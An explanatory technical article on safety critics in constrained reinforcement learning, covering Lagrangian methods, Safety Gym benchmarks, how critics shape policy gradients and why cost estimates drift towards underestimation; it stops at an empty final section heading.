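# Safety Critics in Reinforcement Learning and the Regularisation of Their Training

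## Costs, budgets and safety critics

A safety critic is a function, learned from experience, that predicts how much harm will follow if a machine takes a given action in a given situation. It is used in safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error while trying to keep the errors few. The critic's predictions steer the system away from dangerous actions. If they are too high, the system avoids actions that are safe, and if they are too low, it takes actions that are dangerous. Researchers have several ways of constraining the critic during training, but they disagree about whether it should err towards predicting too much harm or too little. Some methods lower its predictions and others raise them.

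In reinforcement learning, a learner, called the agent, interacts with an environment in a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes a state s (for a robot, its velocity and sensor readings) and takes an action a (say, a force on each motor). The environment then produces a new state and a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy π, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The return is the total reward over a run. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

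### The constrained problem

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try harmful things. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons why subtracting a penalty from the reward for each harmful action works badly. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not guarantee safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They proposed separating the reward for the task from a cost for breaking safety rules, and putting a limit on the cost.

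The formal name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. Written out, the agent must find the policy π that will

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many runs, c_t is the cost at step t (usually 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 if not), and d is the cost budget. The mathematics predates deep learning by some way. Altman (1998) studied such problems through Lagrange multipliers and linear programming, and his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Harm to people or robots was a later application.

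The budget limits only an average, so a policy whose episodes alternate between no violations and 50 violations satisfies a budget of 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and they propose measuring how many costly steps occur in a row. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list as alternatives a limit on the mean cost per step and a probabilistic constraint, in which total cost must stay under the limit with at least a set probability. A limit on the expected sum remains the usual choice.

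Discounting also creates a less obvious problem, because Ray and colleagues state the budget for the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, while most critics learn a discounted sum. If a policy breaks a rule on average once every 40 steps, at a cost of 1 each time, its expected cost over 1,000 steps is 25, but its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is about 2.5. Comparing a critic's output directly with the budget can therefore understate the cost by a factor of ten.

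A more basic objection to the approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not remove this difficulty. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a rule like "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling widgets.

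### The Lagrange multiplier

Most methods in this field solve the constrained problem by turning it into an unconstrained one with an adjustable price on cost. Write J_R for the expected return and J_C for the expected cumulative cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm changes the policy so as to raise L, and changes the Lagrange multiplier λ so as to lower it, never letting λ fall below zero. In practice the second part is a one-line update with a small step size η:

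λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Suppose the budget is 25, λ is 0.50, η is 0.01, and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 40. The overspend is 15, so λ rises to 0.65. Before the update, an action that brings one extra unit of reward and 1.8 extra units of cost was worth 1 − 0.50 × 1.8 = 0.10, so the policy would have moved towards it. The same action is now worth 1 − 0.65 × 1.8 = −0.17, so the policy moves away from it. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, λ falls to 0.60 and the action's value is still negative, even though the agent is within its budget.

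A known weakness of the Lagrange multiplier λ is that it lags behind changes in cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. When cost exceeds the budget, λ rises until cost falls, then stays high for a while, so both can oscillate throughout training. The paper adds two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast cost is changing. Because an agent can oscillate around its budget even with a perfect critic, steadier training in an experiment may not be due to a change in the critic.

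The average cost per episode is enough to update the Lagrange multiplier λ, but the agent needs a critic to estimate which of a thousand actions in an episode led to that cost.

### Value functions and the Bellman target

A value function gives the return to expect from a state onwards if the agent follows its policy. An action-value function Q(s,a) gives the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and only then follows the policy. The difference between the two, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Each of these has a twin for cost. The one that matters most here is

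Q_C(s,a) = E[c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + …]

the expected discounted cost that follows from taking action a in state s. A critic is a neural network that approximates a value function, and a cost critic approximates this one.

Waiting for whole episodes to end and adding up their costs would be a slow and noisy way to train it. The usual shortcut starts from the observation that everything after the first term is the same kind of sum, begun one step later and multiplied by γ. This gives the Bellman equation for cost:

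Q_C(s,a) = c + γ E[Q_C(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Training uses the right-hand side as a target and shrinks the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that target. If the agent has just incurred a cost of 1 and the critic predicts 4 for the next state and action, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the critic had predicted 3 for the current state and action, training moves that prediction up towards 4.96.

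The choice of a′ differs from textbook Q-learning, where the target assumes the best available next action. Zhang and Guo (2025) explain in *Safety Modulation* that the agent picks actions for their reward and incurs cost as a by-product, so the target has to average over the actions the policy would take.

Bootstrapping means training a critic towards the observed cost plus its own discounted prediction at the next state, so any error in that prediction also enters the target. A replay buffer stores past steps, from which the algorithm draws its training examples. A target network is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the prediction at the next state, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. On-policy learning uses only fresh data from the current policy, while off-policy learning also uses data from older or different policies.

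### Two things called a safety critic

The term gained currency through two papers of October 2020, and neither of them is about cumulative cost. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to predict the probability of failure, where failure means something like a robot falling over or dropping an object. Their Bellman equation uses an indicator I(s), equal to 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise:

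Q_C(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q_C(s′,a′)]

A failure ends the episode, so it can be counted only once, and the true value is a discounted probability of failure between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of about 0.90. The critic then filters the policy's actions, blocking any whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The agent first learns in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, and then uses the same critic in a new task where failures matter more.

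Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work that had already added a separate estimate of risk to Q-learning. In their own work, they emphasised the transfer of learned caution from one task to another.

The other paper, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), keeps the failure-probability critic but deliberately makes it overestimate danger. Before each move, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the predicted risk. If the risk is too high, it redraws up to 100 times, and if no draw passes, it takes the least risky one.

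Zhang and Guo use a cumulative critic. They overstate its difference from the critics in the two earlier papers when they say that those papers permit no safety violations during exploration. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the expected probability of failure, and they state that zero failures is impossible for an agent that has to learn from a failure signal. The two kinds of critic are closely related. If the only cost is a 1 at the moment of failure and the episode stops there, the undiscounted sum of costs is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure.

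In practice, failure critics and cost critics differ in scale and use. A failure critic's true values cannot exceed 1, and methods usually compare its output with a threshold for each action. A cost critic with γ = 0.99 and costs of 0 or 1 can have true values up to 100, and methods use it to keep the total cost of an episode within a budget. An overestimate of 0.5 would therefore make a failure critic useless but barely affect a cost critic on this scale.

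### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on safety critics comes from one family of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the first set, *Safety Gym*, in November 2019, and the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed it among the most popular public benchmarks in the field.

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot faces three tasks. In Goal it must reach a marked area, in Button it must press the highlighted button among several, and in Push it must move a box to a target. The dangers are circular hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step in which the robot makes unsafe contact or enters a hazard zone incurs a cost of 1, however many rules it breaks at once.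 Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many. The layout changes at random every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 per episode, which later work has largely kept. This allows unsafe contact on 2.5 per cent of steps. That rate would be unacceptable for a real robot near people, so the budget makes sense only as a common standard for comparing methods.

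The first results showed how much the constraint reduces return. Ray and colleagues' baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update, run without regard to cost. Over the 18 environments with dangers, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier removed about 97 per cent of the baseline's cost above the budget but kept 24 per cent of its return, and essentially none of it on the Doggo robot. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method built to respect the budget at every update, kept 78 per cent of the return but also 59 per cent of the excess cost.

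*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark after its underlying software went out of support. It added an ant and a racing car, tasks such as running in a circle between walls, a set of tasks with speed limits, and a library of 16 algorithms. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, its version of PPO with a multiplier ended at 1.50 times the budget. OpenAI's original code for nominally the same algorithm ended within the budget, at 0.77 times. Gaps of that size between two different methods, often measured over three random seeds, are therefore weak evidence that either is better.

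### Ways to restrain a critic

Five devices recur in attempts to keep a critic's estimates under control.

- An output penalty adds β Q_C(s,a)² to the critic's training error, which pulls its predictions towards zero.
- Weight decay penalises the squared size of the network's parameters, and so affects the predictions only indirectly.
- A value cap clips the critic's prediction or its training target to a fixed range, such as zero to the budget.
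- Change clipping limits how far a prediction may move from its previous value in one round of updates, as some versions of PPO do.
- Gradient-norm clipping scales down a parameter update when its gradient exceeds a set length.

Weight decay and output penalties are easy to confuse, because "L2 regularisation" commonly means weight decay, while Zhang and Guo use nearly the same phrase for an output penalty. They set β to 0.1 and limit the prediction to between zero and the budget when they use it to reshape the reward. They say both measures are meant to prevent overestimates of future cost, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues set out to produce them.

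## How a safety critic steers the policy gradient

A penalty or a clip changes a critic's predictions, and how much this matters depends on how the algorithm uses them. Suppose that in some state a critic predicts costs of 4, 6 and 9 for three actions. An algorithm may use the level of a prediction (to check whether 9 is over the limit), the ranking of the actions (4 is better than 6), or the slope, meaning how fast the predicted cost rises as the action changes slightly. Adding 10 to every prediction changes the level but not the ranking or the slope, so it can harm an algorithm that checks costs against a limit without affecting one that uses only the ranking or the slope. Halving every prediction preserves only the ranking.

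A critic can influence the policy in four common ways. An algorithm can subtract a cost term from the advantage, differentiate the critic, reweight the reward, or change actions before the agent executes them.

### Subtracting a cost advantage

Write θ for the parameters of the policy network. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the objective fastest. PPO and its relatives estimate it in the likelihood-ratio form:

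∇_θ J = E[A(s,a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)]

The factor ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction that increases the probability of action a, and the advantage A sets the sign and size of the step. Actions that turned out better than the policy's average become more likely, and the others less likely. The formula does not require a derivative of the critic.

Cost has an advantage of its own, A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) − V_C(s), where V_C(s) is the expected cost averaged over the policy's actions in that state. It is positive for actions that cost more than average. PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, simply replaces A with

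A_R − λ A_C

where A_R is the ordinary reward advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a small code change to an existing algorithm.

Suppose the policy picks the three actions above equally often, and their reward advantages are −1, 0 and 1. The average predicted cost is 6.33, so the cost advantages are −2.33, −0.33 and 2.67. With λ at 0.2, the combined advantages are −0.53, 0.07 and 0.47, and the policy moves towards the action with the highest predicted cost. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.17, 0.17 and −0.33, and the policy moves away from that action.

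If every prediction of Q_C is 10 too high, V_C is also 10 too high, and the error cancels in the advantage, A_C = Q_C − V_C. The budget d cancels in the same way. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for steering robots through crowds, notes that a constant term has an advantage of zero because it does not depend on the action. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to overlook this. It subtracts the budget from the cost at each step, on the grounds that A_C is then positive when the vehicle is over budget. With an accurate value function, however, A_C still averages zero over the policy's actions. The subtraction lowers Q_C and V_C equally, at least when actions do not affect episode length.

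The budget instead affects the policy through λ. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, starts each round by updating λ from the average cost of recent episodes, and then updates the policy. The λ update does not use the critic, so an error in the level of the critic's estimates does not distort it. OmniSafe also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which keeps a large λ from inflating the policy update. As λ grows, the result approaches −A_C, which trains the agent only to reduce cost.

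This arrangement also tolerates errors of scale. If the critic halves every difference between actions, the policy at first gives cost too little weight, so measured cost exceeds the budget and λ rises until it compensates for the halving. The agent breaks rules while λ is adjusting. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that the algorithms are sensitive to the starting value and learning rate of λ, which lead to low reward if they are too large and violations if they are too small.

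Critic errors that differ from state to state distort the comparison between actions. PPO usually estimates advantages from a state-value critic V_C by adding up the one-step errors c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), where c is the cost of the step. If V_C is 10 too high everywhere and γ is 0.99, each one-step error is 0.1 too low whatever the agent does. But if V_C is 10 too high only at s′, it overstates the cost of the action that led there by 9.9. PPO-Lagrangian therefore needs the critic to get the ranking of actions and the relative sizes of the gaps between them right, but not the overall level of its estimates.

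*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) keeps the likelihood-ratio form but uses a ratio instead of a difference. The method takes the predicted cost of actions close to a, weights it by the probability that the policy picks them, and divides by the state's average predicted cost. The negative of this ratio is a score between −1 and 0, which the method adds to the reward value with a fixed coefficient. Doubling every prediction leaves the score almost unchanged, but adding 10 to every prediction changes it, so the score again depends partly on the level of the predictions. The probability weighting also gives a worse score to whichever of two equally costly actions the policy already favours, so the term encourages variety as well as safety.

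### Differentiating the critic

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 use policies that output the action itself, such as a force on a motor, rather than a probability for each action. The algorithm can then compute from the critic how cost would change if the force were slightly larger, and adjust the policy accordingly. In the Lagrangian versions the policy minimises −Q_R + λQ_C, where Q_R is the reward critic. The chain rule gives

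∇_θ J = E[(∇_a Q_R(s,a) − λ ∇_a Q_C(s,a)) ∇_θ π_θ(s)], with a = π_θ(s)

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) does the same with random actions. Its policy computes an action from the state and a random draw, so the derivative still passes through the action. Its objective also includes a bonus for randomness. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes the Lagrangian versions of SAC and PPO. SAC's objective contains Q_C itself, while PPO's contains only the cost advantage.

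Suppose a little more force raises predicted reward at a rate of 3 per unit and predicted cost at a rate of 4. With λ at 0.5, the net slope is 3 − 2 = 1, so the policy increases the force. With λ at 1, the net slope is −1, so the policy reduces it. Whether the critic predicts a cost of 5 or 500 at that point makes no difference, because the policy update uses only the slope.

The critic's slope can be unreliable because the usual training loss compares only the critic's predictions with target values and does not check the slope. A critic that is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere can still slope the wrong way over a short range of actions. The algorithm also evaluates the slope at the action the current policy proposes, which may be absent from the replay buffer. Ranking actions correctly is not enough either, because two critics that rank all actions in the same order can have quite different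 slopes, and the algorithm weighs the slope against reward.

The overall level of the critic's predictions still matters because it affects the multiplier λ. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the usual off-policy method, in which λ rises or falls according to the critic's average prediction minus the budget. If the true cost is 24, the estimate 26 and the budget 25, λ keeps rising although the policy is within its budget. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a badly wrong reward estimate can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the algorithm has to compare a cost estimate with a fixed threshold. This is a sound point about λ, but the gradient doesn't require λ to come from the critic. An off-policy algorithm can instead update λ using the measured cost of recent episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian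 does.

Some variants also make the gradient depend on the level of predicted cost. Wu and colleagues replace λ with max(0, λ − k(d − Q_C)), where Q_C is averaged over states and k is a positive constant. With λ at 0.5, k at 0.1 and a budget d of 25, an average prediction of 28 raises the weight on the cost slope to 0.8, and one of 22 lowers it to 0.2. Stooke and colleagues similarly add a term for the current violation to the multiplier, but they use measured rather than predicted cost.

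*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) penalises only max(0, Q_C − threshold). Below the threshold this penalty is zero, so the critic's slope has no effect. For example, if the threshold is 5 and the critic predicts a cost of 4.9 when the true cost is 8, the policy receives no safety signal, however accurate the slope.

### Reweighting the reward

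Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), the method of Zhang and Guo, has no Lagrange multiplier. It multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the critic. They object that earlier methods of this sort penalise an agent only for the cost it has already incurred and so react too late. At each step, SMPO therefore computes a total estimated cost

G_t = c_0 + … + c_{t−1} + Q_C(s_t,a_t)

which is the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's prediction of the cost to come. Ideally, they argue, the reward would stay as it is while G is within the budget and become a very large negative number once G exceeds it. A rule like that jumps abruptly at d and has no useful gradient, so they approximate it with a smooth weight:

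f(G) = [b^d / (b^d − 1)] × [1 − b^(G − d)]

The policy then learns from f × r instead of r. The base b, which must exceed 1, sets how sharply the weight falls. Zhang and Guo use b = 3 with a budget of d = 25. The fraction in front makes the weight exactly 1 when G is 0. It has almost no other effect with these values, because 3^25 is about 850 billion.

| Total estimated cost G | Weight f | Slope of the weight, f′ |
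|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.996 | −0.005 |
| 24 | 0.667 | −0.37 |
| 25 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 26 | −2 | −3.3 |
| 28 | −26 | −30 |
| 30 | −242 | −267 |

Far below the budget, the critic's errors hardly matter. One that moves G from 10 to 14 changes the weight by less than 0.00001. Near the budget, small errors can dominate the update. In a batch of 100 steps, each with a reward of 1 and a true total of 24, every weighted reward should be 0.667. If the critic overestimates by 4 at a single step, that step gets −26, equal in magnitude to 39 ordinary steps. If it overestimates by 6, the step gets −242 and outweighs the other 99 combined, whose sum is 66. Many versions of PPO rescale advantages to a standard spread within each batch, which would limit the size of the update but almost erase the differences among the other 99 steps. An underestimate is just as serious. If the true total is 28 and the estimate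 is 24, an action that should get −26 gets 0.667.

Limiting the critic's output to the budget, as SMPO does, does not remove the problem, because a prediction of 25 added to a cost of 5 already incurred still gives a total of 30. Zhang and Guo allow for poor predictions early in training by lowering the budget steadily from 50 to 25 over the first 50 epochs, or 1.5 million of the 10 million steps. They also tried bases of 2 and 4, which give weights of −31 and −1,023 when the total is 30 and the budget is 25. The larger base enforced the limit better but led to slightly less reward.

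Because the weight depends on the critic, and expected future cost depends on the policy, SMPO's gradient has two terms:

∇_θ J = E[Σ γ^t f(G_t) r_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) + Σ γ^t r_t f′(G_t) ∇_θ Q_C(s_t,a_t)]

The left-hand sum is a likelihood-ratio gradient with the weighted reward in place of the advantage. In Zhang and Guo's formula, each action gets credit only for the reward at its own step, although it also affects later rewards. The standard formula uses the sum of rewards from that step onwards. Zhang and Guo build their implementation on PPO, which normally estimates that sum.

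The right-hand sum changes the policy so as to lower predicted cost. It needs ∇_θ Q_C, which at first sight is zero, since the critic is a separate network that does not contain θ. The true expected cost does depend on θ, however, because the policy chooses all the later actions. Zhang and Guo recover this dependence from the Bellman equation, using the next state the agent actually observed instead of an average over possible ones:

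Q_C(s_t,a_t) ≈ c_t + γ Σ_a π_θ(a|s_{t+1}) Q_C(s_{t+1},a)

The cost c_t does not depend on θ once the action is fixed. Differentiating the rest with the product rule gives

γ Σ_a [Q_C(s_{t+1},a) ∇_θ π_θ(a|s_{t+1}) + π_θ(a|s_{t+1}) ∇_θ Q_C(s_{t+1},a)]

They keep the part with ∇_θ π_θ and leave out the part with ∇_θ Q_C, which would lead on to the state after next, and so on. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, what remains is

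∇_θ Q_C(s_t,a_t) ≈ γ E[Q_C(s_{t+1},a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s_{t+1})]

with a drawn from the policy. When the reward is positive, f′ makes the whole term negative, and the policy becomes less likely to choose costly actions at the next step.

The full derivation gives one such term for every future step, with weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 99 when γ = 0.99. SMPO's shortcut keeps only the first term, which has a weight of 0.99. That term may still point in a useful direction, but it accounts for only the next decision. Its size also depends heavily on the critic's level through f′, which is 3^8, or 6,561, times larger at a total of 28 than at 20.

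A more serious problem is that a negative weight makes a negative reward positive. In Safety Gym's Goal task, the reward at most steps is how much closer the robot has moved to the target, so moving away earns a negative reward. At an estimated total of 28, a step towards the target worth 0.01 becomes −0.26, and a step away worth −0.01 becomes +0.26. An agent over its budget therefore learns to move away from the target, whether the hazards are ahead of it or behind it. The other term in the gradient also changes sign, which makes costly actions more likely. If the reward is exactly zero, both terms are zero and a dangerous step carries no penalty of its own.

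Zhang and Guo describe the weight as multiplying "the original positive reward", so they presume positive rewards, but they do not say how SMPO treats negative ones. Mhamed and Gu (2023) address negative rewards explicitly in an earlier method, *SCPO*, which multiplies the reward by the estimated probability that the episode will stay within its cost limit. They assume that rewards are never negative, and add a constant where they are. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, it can reduce an unsafe action's reward to zero but cannot make a negative reward positive.

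A weight that cannot fall below zero may penalise unsafe actions too little. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, weighting reduces the advantage of a high-reward action that breaks the limit half the time only from 90 to 40. Raising the probability to the fourth power reduces it to −3.75. They also add an explicit cost term so that the method can distinguish between actions that are equally likely to break the limit but incur different costs.

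Mhamed and Gu include the cost so far in the state that the policy observes, and their reason applies to SMPO as well. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the cost limit is 5, and one of two places gives a reward but adds a cost of 1 per step. The best plan is to stay there for five steps and then leave, but an agent that cannot see the running total of cost cannot tell when to leave. SMPO's weight depends on this total, while its policy, as Zhang and Guo define it, depends only on the state. The same action in the same state can therefore get a weight of 0.996 in one episode and −26 in another because of a running total that the policy cannot observe.

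The sum G also adds a discounted prediction to an undiscounted running total, so even an accurate critic understates the cost to come. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 every 20 steps, which is twice the budget over a full episode, the weight stays close to 1 until the agent has incurred a cost of nearly 20, about 400 steps into the episode. But the running total is measured, so even a critic that predicts far too little cannot delay the penalty indefinitely.

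*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of multiplying the reward by a factor. Its critic predicts whether the agent will incur any cost and how soon, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty is this prediction times λ and a fixed coefficient. λ is updated from measured episode costs, even though training uses off-policy data. A constant overestimate by the critic lowers every reward by the same amount, and no error can change a reward by more than λ times the coefficient. The penalty works the same way for positive and negative rewards. The policy then learns to imitate the candidate actions it generated that the reward critic scores highly, so its update does not use the slope of either critic.

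Subtraction thus needs little more from the safety critic than a sound ranking of states by risk. SMPO needs the critic's predicted level of cost to be accurate to within about one unit when the total is near the budget, even if the ranking and slope are correct.

### Screening and correcting actions

A critic can also filter actions between the policy and the environment. Srinivasan and colleagues block actions whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues resample until an action passes. Both methods compare the prediction with a fixed number, so they depend on the predicted value itself as well as on how the critic ranks actions. With a threshold of 0.10, for example, an action with a predicted risk of 0.08 is accepted and one with 0.12 is rejected. Only the fallback of choosing the least risky sampled action can work from a ranking alone.

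*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) shrinks risky actions instead of blocking them. A separate network, the regulator, multiplies each component of the action by a factor between 0 and 1. It learns to minimise the predicted cost of the scaled action minus the logarithm of the factor, with a fixed coefficient on each term. The logarithm stops the regulator from reducing every action to zero. For example, if both coefficients are 1 and the predicted cost is 4 times the factor, the best factor is 1/4. Adding 10 to every prediction would not change this result, because the regulator's training relies on the critic's slope. However, the regulator also takes the predicted cost as an input, so a sudden shift in its level could still disturb the regulator.

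The method assumes that smaller actions are safer. Dawood and colleagues state this assumption and test the method on tasks that penalise a robot for exceeding a speed limit, where the assumption is reasonable. They report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. The assumption fails when a car is heading for a wall and must brake hard, because scaling down the braking force would make a collision more likely.

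Intervening in this way changes the data used to compute the policy gradient. If the policy proposes a force of 1.0 and the robot applies 0.25, the resulting reward and cost come from applying 0.25. If an on-policy algorithm such as PPO credits them to 0.25, it treats that action as one the policy sampled, which it wasn't. Crediting them to 1.0 keeps the formula valid but makes the correction part of the environment, which leaves the policy little incentive to stop proposing forces that the correction will reduce.

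Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions from any source, and Dawood and colleagues store and train on only the executed actions. Their policy learns from reward alone, evaluated at the scaled action, and receives no gradient from the cost critic. Because the policy never learns to avoid harm by itself, it is safe only with the regulator, even after training.

Liu and colleagues also search for safer actions, but use them only in training. For each state in a batch, they try 15 small random changes to the policy's action, looking for one that stays close to the original and reduces the amount by which predicted cost exceeds the budget. If they find one, they pull the policy towards it. The robot still executes the policy's own actions, so the data still come from the policy. On a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, this lowered the average cost of Lagrangian SAC from 22.1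 to 7.0 and roughly doubled its reward. On a button-pressing task, it lowered cost from 26.9 to 14.4 with a small loss of reward. Because the search compares predicted cost with the budget, it depends on the level of the critic's predictions. Liu and colleagues first subtract an estimate of the critic's average error, a correction they call a heuristic.

The filter can also be a learned model that predicts the next state. Kwon and colleagues screen actions with such a model and use their cost critic only to train the policy.

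When a critic screens actions, wrongly blocking a safe action tends to be a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly allowing a dangerous one. If the critic allows a dangerous action, the agent executes it and the critic learns from the outcome. If the critic blocks a safe action, the agent never tries it, so the buffer receives no example showing that the critic's prediction was too high. The critic can then correct itself only by generalising from similar actions that it allowed.

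## Why cost estimates drift and why small errors matter

A cost critic can be right on average and still mislead the policy, because training moves the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost. Some of these actions do have a low cost, but the critic underestimates the cost of others.

### Selecting underestimated actions

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described this mechanism for reward in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning builds its target from the highest predicted value among the next actions. If the predictions contain random errors that average zero, the highest one usually has a positive error, so the target is too high on average. For cost the bias is reversed, and an agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated.

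Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and the critic's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is too low by about 1.54 on average. A policy that picks the action with the lowest prediction therefore picks one with an average predicted cost of 3.46 and a true cost of 5. The average underestimate would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. A motor force can take any value in a range, so the policy has a great many actions to choose from, although the critic's errors on neighbouring forces are similar.

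Errors can arise even without randomness in the environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a few states, one curve for each of ten equally good actions. The highest curve still lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but strayed further from the true value between samples, which made the bias worse. They also proved a lower bound on the bias. Applied to costs, the bound means that if the errors on ten equally costly actions average exactly zero and have a root-mean-square size of 1, the lowest prediction is at least 0.33 too low.

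The size of the bias depends on how similar the actions' values are. Thrun and Schwartz showed that it is greatest when all actions have the same true value, and that it disappears when the error range of the best action does not overlap that of the next best. They expected it to be large in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and small in games with few good moves. Most Safety Gym tasks involve navigation, so critics trained on them are likely to be susceptible to it.

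A Lagrangian policy picks actions with a high value of Q_R − λQ_C rather than minimising cost alone, so the bias in cost should depend on λ. To see how much, suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward critic makes independent errors of the same size as the cost critic's.

| λ | Average error in the chosen action's predicted cost | Average error in its predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
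| 0 | 0 | +1.54 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | +1.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | +1.38 |
| 1 | −1.09 | +1.09 |
| 5 | −1.51 | +0.30 |

When λ is zero, predicted cost has no effect on the policy, so the policy does not favour actions because their cost is underestimated. An agent that stays well within its budget should therefore have almost no selection bias in its cost estimates. The bias should be strongest after a run of violations has raised λ, which is when the agent most needs accurate estimates.

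Wu and colleagues use the selection argument to explain why off-policy Lagrangian methods underestimate cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to constrained methods in general. Its formal version for methods with a separate policy network assumes that the critic's predictions are not too high, on average, for the policy that accurate costs would have produced. If those predictions start out too high, the argument does not establish that minimisation will make them too low.

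### How bootstrapping spreads the error

An underestimate at one state lowers the training target for the state before it. In the ten-action example with a discount factor of 0.99, the target one step back is 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too low. If the critic learns that target, and the policy again picks the lowest of ten predictions with fresh errors, the target two steps back is 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03 too low. If this repeats at every step, the target ten steps back is 14.6 too low.

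That calculation is a worst case because it assumes that, at every state, all actions are equally costly, their errors are independent, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost. SAC and PPO sample actions from a stochastic policy, and a target that averages over those samples includes only part of the bias. Online training also corrects some underestimates, though the agent may violate a safety constraint in the process.

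Thrun and Schwartz saw errors grow far beyond the range of possible values. Their simulated robot had five actions and had to steer round an obstacle to a goal worth a reward of 1, so no true value could exceed 1. With one type of neural network, the learned values were frequently too high by 10 or more.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that estimation errors differ between states in practice, and that bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better than others. When the estimates are of cost, this could give a route beside a hazard a lower estimated cost than a clear one.

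Using observed costs in place of predictions weakens the effect. For this reason, Thrun and Schwartz recommended targets that include several steps of actual reward. If the target is the sum of all costs observed until the end of the episode, it contains no prediction and so passes on no earlier error. Such sums are noisy, and a policy update may still favour actions that were merely lucky in one batch. But an on-policy algorithm evaluates the new policy with new episodes, so errors from luck do not build up from one update to the next. Off-policy algorithms cannot simply use these sums, because the later costs in a stored episode depend on the actions of an older policy.

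### Sparse costs and rare failures

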